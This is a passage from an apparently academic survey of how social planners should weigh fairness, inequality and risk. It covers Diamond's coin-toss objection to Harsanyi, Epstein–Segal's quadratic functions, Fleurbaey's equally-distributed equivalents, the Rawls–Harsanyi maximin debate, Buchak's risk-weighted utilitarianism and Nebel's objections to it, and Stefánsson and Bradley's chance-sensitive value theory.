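Suppose the clinic has tossed the coin and Ann has won. If the planner then reapplies the ex ante function, giving Ann the treatment scores 3.16 and tossing again scores 4.47. The planner therefore tosses again, and since the same reasoning applies after every toss, nobody ever gets treated. Roger Myerson, Broome and Peter Hammond have raised objections of this kind.

Epstein and Segal reply that the planner is wrong to forget the first toss, because once Ann has won it, she and Bob no longer have equal claims. A policy of tossing again whenever Ann wins gives her a 25% chance of the treatment and Bob a 75% chance. Its ex ante score is √2.5 + √7.5, or about 4.32, which is less than the 4.47 for a single toss. They propose that after the toss the planner should prefer one option to another exactly when, before the toss, she would have preferred a plan containing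 the first to an otherwise identical plan containing the second. She then has no reason to depart from her plan.

They illustrate the rule with two people, one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health adds 10 to a person's utility. One unit of money adds 2, and both units together add 3. The planner multiplies the two people's expected utilities, and her best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. If person 1 wins the toss and the planner multiplies their utilities again, keeping to the plan scores 12 × 2 = 24, while giving all the money to person 2 scores 10 × 3 = 30, so she would break her promise to divide the money equally.

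Under Epstein and Segal's rule she uses an updated function instead,

u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂,

which takes account of how each person would have fared if the coin had landed the other way. The original plan now scores 172, and giving person 2 all the money scores 156. Person 1 receives more weight because person 2 had the better prospects in the outcome that didn't happen.

This answers the objection that the planner would keep tossing coins forever, but it makes the planner's decisions depend on events that never occurred. Two planners with the same patients and treatments may have to act differently because one of them tossed a coin yesterday. Critics who think that only the remaining options should matter will not accept this. Diamond's supporters think respect for a fair procedure requires it, and most people would object if the clinic ignored the first toss.

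### A quadratic function

Epstein and Segal also show which ex ante functions follow from a set of axioms. They keep Harsanyi's assumptions about individuals and ex ante Pareto, and they require the planner's ranking to be continuous. They replace her independence axiom with randomization preference, which contradicts it, and mixture symmetry, which is a weaker form of it:

- *Randomization preference*: if two prospects are equally good overall, but one person prefers the first and another prefers the second, then a fair toss between them is better than either.
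- *Mixture symmetry*: if two prospects are equally good overall, then a gamble with a one-third chance of the first and a two-thirds chance of the second is as good as a gamble with these chances reversed. The same holds for any other split.

They prove that the planner must then rank prospects by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities,

W = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼUᵢUⱼ + Σᵢ bᵢUᵢ,

where the coefficients make W rise with each person's expected utility and favour mixtures of equally good prospects. One version that treats people alike is, for two people with expected utilities a and b,

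W = k(a² + b²) + 2ab, with k at least 0 and below 1.

As k approaches 1, W approaches (a + b)², which ranks prospects the same way as the plain sum. When k is ½, Lottery and Common risk score 75, Fixed scores 50 and Safe scores 48. This planner wants a fair lottery but would still rather treat Ann outright than give both patients the ordinary treatment. When k is 0, she cares more about equality, and Safe scores 32 while Fixed scores 0. The formula ranks prospects the same way as the square of average expected utility minus (1 − k)/(1 + k) times the variance between people, so k controls how heavily inequality counts.

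Mixture symmetry rules out many other functions. For example, the ex ante square-root function gives both (4, 0) and (1, 1) a score of 2. A gamble with a two-thirds chance of (4, 0) and a one-third chance of (1, 1) has expectations of 3 and ⅓ and a score of 2.31. With the chances reversed, the expectations are 2 and ⅔ and the score is 2.23. Epstein and Segal argue that a planner who ranks the two prospects equally has judged that people's competing claims balance, so preferring one of these gambles would reveal a bias.

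That is easy to accept for mirror images such as (10, 0) and (0, 10), but it is harder to see what the bias would be with (4, 0) and (1, 1), which differ in more than whom they favour. Epstein and Segal acknowledge that any function which favours mixtures in the required way can express a concern for fair chances. The quadratic form depends mainly on mixture symmetry. Mongin and Pivato add that the result, like Harsanyi's, uses von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so Sen's doubts about whether these measure welfare apply to it too.

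### Accidents of birth and life chances

Harsanyi also replied to Diamond that nature's "great lottery of life" has already decided who is born with which advantages, and he asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be any fairer. If the clinic always treats the patient with green eyes, one could say that each patient had a fair chance before birth.

Epstein and Segal accept that nature's lottery can sometimes be enough. They agree with Harsanyi, for example, that reshuffling everybody's genes at random would bring no moral gain, because nature has already distributed them by chance. But their theory leaves open when the history of relevant chances begins. If it begins before birth and society has always had a rule of drafting green-eyed people first, the rule may be fair. If it begins when the army needs a soldier, the green-eyed and blue-eyed candidates may have equal claims, and a draft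 lottery would be better. An ex ante planner has to settle this starting point before she can use her social welfare function.

Harsanyi's impartial observer faces two kinds of risk. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, call the risk of being one person or another an accident of birth, and the risk that a person actually faces a life chance. They question whether the observer must treat the two alike. Under Fixed, she has a 50% chance of being Ann, who is certain to receive the treatment. Under Lottery, she has a 50% chance of receiving it whoever she turns out to be. Her overall chance is 50% under both, so Harsanyi's observer is indifferent between them.

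They assume that each individual satisfies independence for life chances and that the observer satisfies it for accidents of birth. They do not assume that she satisfies it for mixtures of both, as Harsanyi did. Her function is then

V = Σᵢ zᵢφᵢ(Uᵢ),

where zᵢ is her probability of being person i and each φᵢ is an increasing function. Grant and colleagues prove that the φ functions flatten out, as the square root does, exactly when she prefers life chances to accidents of birth. With square roots, she gives Fixed 1.58 and Lottery 2.24, half their ex ante scores. If she is indifferent between the two kinds of risk, the φ functions are straight lines and Harsanyi's sum returns.

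The φ functions can also differ from person to person. If Ann is more comfortable with risk than Bob, the observer may prefer to face a given gamble as Ann. The observer uses the same φ for both only if she does not mind which of them she is when they face similar risks. Harsanyi's axioms rule out this concern as well, because under them every risk counts as if the observer alone bore it.

The theorem gives the ex ante family a foundation that the aggregation theorem did not. It also shows that the dispute with Harsanyi is mainly about whether a chance that Bob really has is worth more than the thought that he might have been born as Ann. The axioms do not settle that question, but they show that a planner can say yes and still be consistent.

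### Combining the two views

Someone might think that Lottery is better than Fixed because it gives Bob a chance, and that Common risk is better than Lottery because it leaves the patients equal. None of the functions so far produces both rankings. Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler, whose 1997 paper supplied these three options, proposed a class of functions that can. The planner starts with several sets of weights, each with a weight for every person in every state. Each set yields a weighted average of welfare, and an option's score is the lowest of these averages.

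In an example by Mongin and Pivato, one set of weights gives Ann 0.3 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2, and gives Bob 0.2 and 0.1. Another set swaps the two states, and two more swap Ann and Bob. Common risk then scores 5, Lottery and Safe score 4, and Fixed scores 3. Preferring Lottery to Fixed violates state dominance, and preferring Common risk to Lottery violates ex ante Pareto. Gajdos and Maurin's functions, which take a weighted average of an ex ante and an ex post score, can also violate both principles. Fleurbaey objects that such compromises combine the drawbacks of the two approaches.

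His own solution keeps state dominance and limits ex ante Pareto to cases he thinks nobody could object to. If everyone would be as well off as everyone else in every state, the population is like a single person taking a risk, and the planner should follow people's expected welfare. She should also respect unanimity when there is no risk.

To apply these conditions, the planner replaces each outcome with its *equally-distributed equivalent*, the level of welfare that would be just as good if everybody had it. State dominance implies that the replacement does not change the value of the prospect. Inequality has now disappeared from every state, so she can compare prospects by their expected equivalents. With a function φ that flattens out, the equivalent of an outcome can be

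φ⁻¹((1/n) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ)).

For (10, 0) and the square root, this means averaging √10 and √0 and squaring the result, which gives 2.5, so Fixed and Lottery both score 2.5. Common risk has equivalents of 10 and 0, so it scores 5, and Safe scores 4. Unlike the simple ex post function, Fleurbaey's ranks Common risk above Safe, as both patients do. It still ranks Safe above Lottery, even though both patients have higher expected welfare under Lottery, because Lottery is certain to produce inequality.

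One objection to Common risk is that a planner should take special care to avoid catastrophes that hit everyone at once. Fleurbaey suspects that people who raise it are worried about later generations. His model already counts everyone affected, including future people, so a separate allowance for them would count them twice.

Another problem is that the function cannot evaluate one group's prospects in isolation. Suppose Ann can have either 4 for certain or a coin toss for 10 or 0, and the choice does not affect Bob. If Bob has 0, the toss scores 1.25 and the certain 4 scores 1. If Bob has 9, the toss scores about 5.87 and the certain 4 scores 6.25. The planner therefore needs to know Bob's welfare to choose for Ann, even if Bob died long ago. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) examines the requirement that the utilities of the dead not affect the choice.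 Under this requirement, a function in Fleurbaey's class must be utilitarian or take a special multiplicative form, which permits aversion to inequality only if individual utilities stay within certain limits.

In *Fair management of social risk*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016) extend the method to cases where expected utility may not be the right measure of how well off people are. They take any reasonable ranking of riskless allocations and extend it to risky ones using equal allocations that are equally good. State dominance always holds, but the planner may violate expected utility theory. If she must also satisfy that theory and a stronger Pareto condition, and her riskless ranking must not depend on people's attitudes to risk, then under mild further assumptions she has to use *maximin*, which judges an allocation by its worst-off member and leaves no room for a moderate concern about inequality.

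Whitmeyer (2026), in *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy*, studies another independence condition, under which an unrelated background risk never changes how a planner ranks two prospects. Together with two other conditions, this makes the value of riskless outcomes a weighted sum, but the planner can still treat a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) differently from ½ each for certain. The planner evaluates the risk in the weighted total under each of many possible sets of welfare weights, then averages the results. If she gives Ann and Bob equal weight under certainty and dislikes risk, she cannot agree with Diamond. This is because Fixed scores 5, while Lottery's weighted total also averages 5 for every set of weights and aversion to risk can only lower its score.

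### Writing fairness into the outcome

Fleurbaey's function ranks Fixed and Lottery equally, so it seems to face Diamond's objection. He answers that welfare numbers should include everything relevant about how an outcome arose. If a fair toss makes (10, 0) better, the numbers are incomplete. Broome had defended this view since 1984, and it lets a planner keep both the coin toss and state dominance.

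Suppose being denied a chance lowers Bob's welfare by 1. Fixed now leads to (10, −1) in both states, while Lottery still leads to (10, 0) or (0, 10). Lottery has the better outcome in each state, so it is preferable by state dominance, and its total welfare is also higher, at 10 rather than 9. The redescription also removes the reason to toss again after Ann wins, because Bob has already had his chance and a second toss would not make his treatment any fairer.

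It is natural to think that unfair treatment can make someone's life go worse. Fleurbaey notes that having had a chance of winning is a purely personal fact about Bob, so it fits into his welfare more easily than the inequality between him and Ann does. But the reply includes no explanation of why the loss should be 1, or why Bob should lose anything if he never learns that a treatment was available. If the planner picks the number because she already prefers Lottery, she cannot use it to justify that preference. She could defend almost any other preference in the same way, and state dominance would then rule out very little. Bradley and Stefánsson agree with Broome that outcomes need careful description, but they point out that this does not settle how to describe them or whether one can do so without contradiction.

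Redescribing outcomes also conflicts with the assumptions of Harsanyi's proof. The proof assumes that the planner can rank every gamble over the outcomes, including those that give one outcome for certain. "Ann is treated after winning a fair toss" cannot be certain, because a toss that Ann is sure to win is not fair. The proof also gives (10, 0) the same value whether it is certain or follows a coin toss, but Broome treats these as different outcomes. Mongin and Pivato similarly argue that another attempt to redescribe outcomes fails because the theorems they discuss need a rich enough range of prospects. Broome can therefore show that preferring Lottery is compatible with adding up welfare, but Harsanyi's proof no longer shows that a planner has to add it up.

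If the clinic gives Ann a 90% chance and Bob a 10% chance, Bob still seems to have a complaint, even though he has some chance. A planner who only has a single deduction for having no chance can't tell how much of it should still apply in Bob's case. To work that out, the planner needs to know what chances of different sizes are worth, which is why Bradley and Stefánsson treat chances as goods in their own right.

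## Caution behind the veil, from Rawls to Buchak (1971–2025)

Harsanyi's impartial observer considers herself equally likely to be either patient and maximises her expected utility, which leads her to add up welfare. Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, rejected both steps. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, keeps the equal chances but makes the observer more cautious. On both Rawls's and Buchak's views, Safe can rank above Fixed, even though Fixed has the larger total.

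### Rawls's case for maximin

Rawls imagines people who have to agree on principles for their society's main institutions from behind a veil of ignorance. They know the general facts of economics and psychology, but not their own class, talents or aims. He calls this the *original position*. They divide *primary goods*, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, which are useful whatever a person's aims are. Rawls argues that they would first secure equal basic liberties for everyone, and then accept economic inequalities only if these improve the prospects of the least advantaged. He calls this second rule the *difference principle*, and it applies maximin to social classes.

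Unlike Harsanyi's observer, these people have no probabilities for who they will be. Rawls accepts that if they assumed equal chances and had no aversion to risk, they would choose the society with the highest average utility. But he thinks such probabilities must be based on evidence, which the veil takes away.

Lacking probabilities does not yet lead to maximin. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four standard rules for choices of this kind, and they disagree about Fixed and Safe:

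- Laplace's rule treats being Ann and being Bob as equally likely, and it picks Fixed by 5 to 4.
- Minimax regret looks at how far each option could fall short of the best available one. Fixed falls short by 4 if the observer turns out to be Bob, and Safe by 6 if she turns out to be Ann, so this rule also picks Fixed.
- Hurwicz's rule averages the best and worst outcomes, and it picks Fixed if the best outcome has a weight above 0.4.
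- Maximin picks Safe.

Rawls therefore relies on two more features of the original position. One is that his principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum, so people have little reason to take risks for more. The other is that the alternatives could lead to something intolerable. For example, some critics of utilitarianism claim that it would justify slavery or serfdom under certain conditions. Utilitarians answer that, given how people and societies work, slavery does not maximise welfare. Rawls thinks the parties would rather secure their liberties directly than let them depend on "uncertain and speculative actuarial calculations".

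These conditions make maximin look sensible, but they also bring its choices close to those of expected utility maximisation. Suppose the guaranteed minimum is worth 9, and the alternative is a gamble between 10 and an intolerable outcome worth 0. Maximin selects the guarantee. Expected utility maximisation does too if the chance of the intolerable outcome is above 10%, so the two rules differ only when the chance is lower.

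### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, criticizes how maximin handles small risks. Someone in New York can take a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst that can happen in New York is a bad job, and the worst on the way to Chicago is a fatal crash, so maximin picks New York however safe the flight is and however good the other job. By the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street. Harsanyi blames maximin's violation of continuity. A bad outcome should matter less as it becomes less likely, but under maximin it keeps its full weight until its probability reaches zero.

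The difference principle judges a policy by how the worst-off people fare, however few they are, just as maximin judges a choice by its worst outcome, however unlikely it is. Suppose one policy gives 999 people 10 units of welfare each and one person 0, while another gives all 1,000 people 1 unit each. Maximin favors the second policy, even though its average is 1 and the first policy's is 9.99.

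Harsanyi's own example is a doctor with two pneumonia patients and enough antibiotic for one. The first patient is otherwise healthy. The other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi thinks the difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. But whoever goes without the drug dies of pneumonia. If that death is equally bad for either patient, maximin is indifferent, and Rawls's refined version, which breaks ties by looking at the next worst-off person, favours the healthy patient. Harsanyi avoids this problem in another case, where a very expensive treatment would slightly help one severely disabled person, and paying for it would deprive many others of higher education. The disabled person is the worst off either way, so maximin requires the treatment no matter how many others lose out.

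Harsanyi also denies that anyone can avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. If she picks the first, she acts as if the candidate has at least a 50% chance of winning. Harsanyi argues that someone who follows maximin likewise acts as if she were almost certain to be the worst-off person, and that nothing could justify that belief.

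This last step is not quite right. The mirror image of Fixed gives the place to Bob. Both score 0 under maximin, but an observer who was certain to be Bob would prefer the mirror image. Someone who follows maximin gives all the weight to the worst position, whoever occupies it, without predicting who she will be. Harsanyi can still object that this is far too much weight, and the objection no longer depends on whether she has probabilities.

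### What Rawls could answer

Rawls had discussed a similar problem himself, in which one option yields either 0 or n and the other yields either 1/n or 1. When n is a million, someone following maximin gives up a possible million to guarantee a millionth. The difference principle seems to have the same fault, since a billion-dollar gain for the rich could be just or unjust depending on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny.

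Rawls answers that such choices do not arise in real societies. The difference principle works together with equal liberties and open access to positions. In a competitive economy, higher rewards for some people pay for training and encourage better work, which helps the worst off, at least up to a point. He also says that the principle applies to a society's basic institutions, not to dividing a stock of goods among particular people.

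This answer removes Harsanyi's medical cases, but if the principle doesn't apply to a doctor with one dose of antibiotic, it gives the clinic no reason to prefer Safe to Fixed either. The answer also relies on facts about how economies behave, much as the utilitarian answer about slavery does. Rawls admits that both theories rely on such facts, and claims only that his relies on them less.

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, offers a different defence. He separates maximin as a standard of fairness from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and defends the standard without using the rule. The Chicago job example therefore doesn't bear on this defence. One of his reasons, as Buchak reports it, is that utilitarianism makes an extreme psychological demand on the people at the bottom, who must accept less so that people with more can gain even more. Better-off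 people can accept a sacrifice more easily because they are still more fortunate. This is a good reason to give the worst off extra weight, but it does not yet justify giving everyone else no weight.

Philosophers still disagree about whether Rawls's parties would choose his difference principle. Johan Gustafsson argued in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2018) that they would not. Motchoulski and Smolenski reply in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness* (2019) that Gustafsson's models must assume that individual rationality carries over to collective choices, which begs the question in favour of utilitarianism.

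### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's middle position starts with a theory of individual choice. In her example, a worker can keep a dull job worth 4 or join a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of an outcome worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01. One can reach this number by starting from the worst outcome and adding the possible gains. The worker is sure of 1, has an 80% chance of at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least another 2, and a 1% chance of 1 more on top:

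1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01.

*Risk-weighted expected utility* (REU) first applies a *risk function* r to each of these probabilities. If the outcomes run from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ, then

REU = u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(chance of uₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The function has r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it never falls as p rises. With r(p) = p, REU equals expected utility. With r(p) = p², the chances of 80%, 30% and 1% get weights of 0.64, 0.09 and 0.0001. The start-up is then worth about 3.10, so the worker keeps the dull job. A bolder worker with r(p) = √p values the start-up at 4.88. Maximin is the extreme case in which r is 0 for every probability below 1.

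With this caution, an extra unit of utility itself counts for less if it comes only in the better outcomes, unlike the caution that comes from a curved utility function such as the square root. Buchak thinks utilities and probabilities do not settle how much worse outcomes should matter compared with better ones, so rational people can have different risk functions. But she does not consider every consistent function reasonable. For example, someone who never leaves the house for fear of an accident gives the worst case too much importance.

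REU violates the independence axiom, and not everyone accepts the theory as an account of rational choice. It appeals partly because it can accommodate the Allais paradox, in which many people make a pair of choices that violates expected utility theory. In *No escape from Allais*, Thoma and Weisberg (2019) argue that REU applies only to "grand world" decisions, whose outcomes specify everything relevant, and that it has difficulty explaining the typical Allais choices in such decisions.

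### Choosing for a stranger

If people may have different risk functions, someone has to decide which one the observer uses. To answer this, Buchak looks at how we choose for other people. In her example, an acquaintance has a sore shoulder, and the cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave a spasm moderately painful and give a pulled muscle mild relief. A person could reasonably choose either for herself. But Buchak thinks that someone who doesn't know the acquaintance's attitude to risk should choose ice for him, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

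Buchak derives the *Risk Principle* from cases like this. When we choose for someone else, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, unless we know that the person has a different attitude, in which case we should use theirs. She contrasts this with choosing ice cream for someone, where the fact that most people prefer chocolate is a reason to buy it. If most people would take a certain risk but a sizeable minority would not, the majority's view isn't a good enough reason to impose the risk on a stranger.

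She explains that we may have to justify our choice to the person afterwards. "It might have been a spasm" is a poor answer to someone left in intense pain by the heat we applied. Someone whose spasm we treated with ice could also ask why we didn't try heat, although this complaint is weaker. Bad outcomes therefore deserve more weight than good ones, but good ones still deserve some.

The shoulder example supports the Risk Principle less than it seems to. The loss in going from mild to intense pain may be greater than the gain in going from moderate pain to relief, in which case an expected-utility maximiser would also choose ice. To support the principle, the loss and the gain would have to be about equal, and then it is less obvious that choosing heat would be wrong.

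### From a cautious observer to rank weights

Buchak's derivation has five premises:

- *Common utilities*: people behind the veil agree on how good each outcome is for each person.
- *Equal chances*: they consider themselves equally likely to be each person.
- *Risk weighting*: they maximise REU.
- *Default caution*: they have the most cautious reasonable risk function.
- *Authority of the veil*: their preferences determine which distribution we should choose.

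She takes common utilities and equal chances from Harsanyi without arguing for them. Equal chances turn a distribution into a gamble, because the observer's chance of having at least a certain level of welfare is the share of people who have it. Putting these shares into the REU formula gives

W = u₁ + r(share with at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(share with uₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

This is *rank-weighted utilitarianism*. Among n people, the kth worst-off person has a weight of r((n − k + 1)/n) − r((n − k)/n). If r(p) = p², the worse off of two people has a weight of ¾ and the better off ¼. With four people, the weights from worst off to best off are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16.

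Fixed guarantees the observer 0 and gives her a 50% chance of 10 more, so it is worth 0 + (½)² × 10 = 2.5. Safe guarantees 4.

| Observer | Fixed | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's, r(p) = p | 5 | 4 |
| Buchak's, with r(p) = p² | 2.5 | 4 |
| Rawls's, maximin | 0 | 4 |

Ann's treatment would have to be worth 8 for Harsanyi's observer to rank Fixed equal to Safe, and 16 for Buchak's. No value would be high enough for Rawls's observer. Buchak's rule still favors the policy that leaves one person in a thousand with 0. That policy scores about 9.98, far above the alternative, which gives everybody 1.

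The square is only an illustration. The argument is for using the most cautious reasonable function, but it doesn't establish which one that is. If some reasonable people come close to maximin, the rule will too.

Buchak calls her view *relative prioritarianism* because a person's weight depends on how well off they are relative to others, not on their absolute level of welfare. She holds that everyone has some claim and that worse-off people have stronger ones, but she does not treat inequality as bad in itself. In her example, the better off can fairly easily accept losing 20 units so that the worse off gain 10, but they may not be able to accept losing 2,000 for the same gain.

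The derivation could also explain why many people accept more risk for themselves than inequality between others. Buchak cites a 1993 study by Nord in which subjects gave the worst off about five times as much weight as the best off when they judged health benefits, though most were far less cautious about their own health. On her view, each person can choose any reasonable attitude to risk for herself, but society has to use the most cautious reasonable one. Using people's typical attitudes instead would, oddly, give extra weight to the very best off as well as the very worst off, because people tend to overweight small chances of both very good and very bad outcomes.

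A critic can challenge default caution with the case of Ann and Bob, who are neutral about risks to their welfare. If we know this, then under the Risk Principle we should use r(p) = p when we choose a gamble for either of them. An observer who uses that function arrives at Harsanyi's scores. Buchak's observer can't do this because the veil hides people's actual attitudes to risk. The best reason for hiding them is that Bob is certain to get nothing under Fixed, so it isn't a gamble for him, and his willingness to take risks with his own life doesn't permit anyone to move welfare from him to Ann. Buchak makes this distinction when she replies to Rawls's charge that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons.

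### Nebel's cases with uncertain results

Buchak considers only distributions that are certain. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, asks how her view applies when results are uncertain. Her view looks promising at first. An ex post planner ranks Safe above Lottery even though each patient's expected welfare is higher under Lottery. But if the patients, Ann and Bob, both have r(p) = p², each values Lottery at only 2.5 and also prefers Safe.

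Nebel shows that this harmony doesn't last. He considers three ways to extend the view, all with r(p) = p² for everyone:

- The ex post method scores the distribution in each state with rank weights and then takes the REU of those scores.
- The ex ante method works out each person's REU and then applies rank weights to the results.
- The veiled method treats each combination of a person and a state as one possibility for the observer and takes the REU of them all.

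In the clinic case, they all give 2.5 to Fixed, Lottery and Common risk, and 4 to Safe, so none of them supports Diamond's preference for the coin toss. They differ in Nebel's cases, which involve two people, Cat and Dan, and two equally likely states.

| Prospect | State 1 (Cat, Dan) | State 2 (Cat, Dan) | REU for Cat, Dan | Ex post | Ex ante | Veiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | (32, 32) | (56, 24) | 38, 26 | 32 | 29 | 30 |
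| D | (32, 28) | (60, 32) | 39, 29 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 32 |
| E | (24, 32) | (56, 32) | 32, 32 | 29 | 32 | 30 |
| F | (52, 24) | (24, 52) | 31, 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |

The ex post method violates ex ante Pareto because it ranks C above D, although both people would prefer D whatever their attitude to risk. Under D, Cat faces 32 or 60 instead of 32 or 56, and Dan faces 28 or 32 instead of 24 or 32. The method ranks D lower because the distribution as a whole is riskier under D.

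The ex ante method ranks E above D, even though D produces the better distribution in either state. In state 1, D gives one person 32 and the other 28, while E gives one person 32 and the other 24. In state 2, D is better for Cat and the same for Dan. The planner knows this and still chooses E, which violates state dominance. If she could find out the state for free before deciding, she would refuse, because the information would lead her to choose D.

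Nebel argues that the observer behind the veil would use the veiled method instead of either of these, because she doesn't know who she is or which state she is in and has no reason to deal with one kind of ignorance before the other. The veiled method has both faults. It ranks F above E, though E is better for both Cat and Dan, and it ranks F above C, though in either state the distribution under C is worth 32 and the one under F only 31.

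This happens because rank weights break separability. Suppose two people can have either 32 each or 16 and 64. The equal split scores higher if two others have 32 each, and the unequal split scores higher if the others have 80 each. Now let a coin decide whether the others get 32 or 80. One plan uses the better split in each case, and another uses the worse. The first plan produces a better distribution whichever way the coin lands. But all four people have exactly the same chances under both plans, so they are indifferent, and so is the observer, who sees only a list of welfare levels and their probabilities. This conflict between state dominance and indifference arises for any theory of distribution that rejects separability, whether or not individuals maximise REU.

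Nebel's objection applies to the combination of risk weighting and the authority of the veil. Equal chances don't cause the problem, since Harsanyi's observer uses them and satisfies both principles. Making the default less cautious wouldn't solve it either, unless the risk function r became a straight line.

A defender of rank weights could say that we should rely on the veil only when results are certain, and use the ex ante or ex post method otherwise. She would then violate only one of the two principles, as most alternatives to the sum do. But she would need to explain why we should trust the observer when results are certain and ignore her when they are not. The ex post method is also hard to combine with Buchak's idea that we should be able to justify a choice to each person, because nobody could justify C to Cat or Dan. Nebel concludes that his cases undermine this argument for rank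 weights but don't refute the rule itself.

### Weithman on equal chances

Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects to the assumption that the observer has an equal chance of being anyone. Buchak's observer needs to know how many people will occupy each position. With r(p) = p², a policy that leaves some people with 0 and gives the rest 10 scores 9.98 if one person in a thousand gets nothing, and 2.5 if half of them do. Maximin scores the policy 0 in both cases, so Rawls's parties don't need to know how many people get nothing.

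These numbers are hard to get when the choice concerns a whole society. To choose average utilitarianism, for example, the parties would have to predict which classes it would produce and how large each would be. The classes depend on which wages would attract enough firefighters and teachers, and those wages depend on how people weigh work against leisure and how much they envy others. Weithman conjectures that nobody could know this from behind the veil.

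Buchak had answered a version of this objection in a 2023 article that Weithman discusses at length. Suppose we discovered laws of human behaviour implying that a certain arrangement always puts 60% of people in the upper class and 20% in each of two others. Buchak argues that the parties should be allowed to use this information, because the veil hides facts that could make people favour themselves, and class sizes don't help anyone do that. If the sizes don't matter morally, a good decision rule will ignore them anyway.

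Weithman replies that the veil has to do more than ensure impartiality. The sizes of a society's social classes depend on its technology, culture and labour markets, and some of these may be unjust. If the parties choose a principle because of such facts, it applies only to societies where the facts hold, and citizens cannot use it to criticise those facts.

The reply depends on a sharp distinction between facts about one society and general facts about people. Rawls allows the parties to know general economics and psychology, and he uses assumptions about competitive economies to answer the penny objection. A law linking institutions to class sizes is not obviously very different, even if it held only under certain conditions. The parties could also estimate the class sizes, but Rawls would ask what evidence they have for their estimates. Stefánsson (2019) argues in *Ambiguity Aversion behind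 the Veil of Ignorance* that if the parties dislike unknown probabilities, they may end up with a different kind of egalitarianism.

Weithman accepts Buchak's other premises for the sake of argument and limits his objection to principles for a society's basic institutions. He allows that her framework may suit questions such as how to distribute scarce medical resources. The clinic's planner knows there are two patients, so she can use equal chances without forecasting anything. Those chances mean only that Ann's and Bob's interests have the same weight at the start, which is how Buchak understands the assumption.

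## Welfare functions that give chances a value of their own (2015–2023)

Harsanyi's and Buchak's observers disagree about how much a half chance of treatment is worth. But both assume *chance neutrality*, which means that once we know the outcome, such as a patient receiving the treatment, it no longer matters how likely that outcome was.

Chance neutrality is plausible for gambling. In an example from *Chance Neutrality and the Swamping Problem for Reliabilism* (2017), someone finds a lottery ticket. Before she knows the result, it makes sense to hope that the ticket comes from a small lottery, where it has a better chance of winning. Once she knows that it has won, that preference would be irrational. Chance neutrality is harder to accept when a patient dies of kidney failure. Diamond's planner thinks it matters whether he had the same chance as other patients of receiving the hospital's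 only kidney, but chance neutrality implies, as Stefánsson notes, that this makes no difference.

In *How Valuable are Chances?*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2015) show that chance neutrality and the *Principal Principle* together imply *linearity*. The Principal Principle requires a person who knows the chance of an event to be exactly that confident that it will happen. Linearity, the core of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, is the claim that the value of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their chances. Stefánsson and Bradley accept the Principal Principle but think a rational person can violate linearity, so they reject chance neutrality as a requirement of rationality.

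### Chances as objects of preference

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive the value of a gamble from the utilities of its prizes. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory in which people assign utilities to propositions, or statements about how the world might be. A proposition's utility is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given the proposition. If a treatment has an 80% chance of leading to a full recovery, with a utility of 10, and a 20% chance of leading to a partial recovery, with a utility of 5, then "Ann receives the treatment" has a utility of 9.

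Stefánsson and Bradley add propositions about chances, such as "Ann has a 50% chance of treatment". Ann can then care about a chance in itself, and about combinations such as going untreated after having had a 50% chance. If a gamble G has the possible outcomes X₁ to Xₙ, its value is

V(G) = Σᵢ (chance of Xᵢ under G) × u(Xᵢ and G).

The formula differs from expected utility only by including "and G". Under chance neutrality, u(Xᵢ and G) equals u(Xᵢ), and the formula becomes the usual average. Without chance neutrality, losing a fair toss can have a different utility from losing without a toss.

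Jeffrey's theory also avoids the problem that Broome's redescribed outcomes caused for Harsanyi's proof, because it assigns no utility to contradictions such as "Ann is certain to be treated and wins the treatment in a fair toss".

### Two coins and the Allais choices

Suppose a person can bet on one of two coins and wins $10 if it lands heads. She knows that the first coin is fair and that the second has either two heads or two tails, but she has no idea which. She is 50% confident of heads in both cases, so expected utility theory and Buchak's theory both give the bets the same value. Yet many people would pay more to bet on the fair coin. They show *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known chances over unknown ones, other things equal. Stefánsson cites experiments that found it in students, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives.

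The chance-sensitive theory explains the difference. Let the prize be worth 10, and let a chance p of winning it be worth 10√p. The trick coin gives her a chance of either 1 or 0, so betting on it is worth the average of 10 and 0, which is 5. The fair coin gives her a known chance of one half, so betting on it is worth 10√0.5, or about 7.07. She prefers the fair coin whenever raising her chance from 0 to 50% adds more value than raising it from 50% to 100%. Bradley (2016), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the value of chances*, calls this the diminishing marginal utility of chances, by analogy with money.

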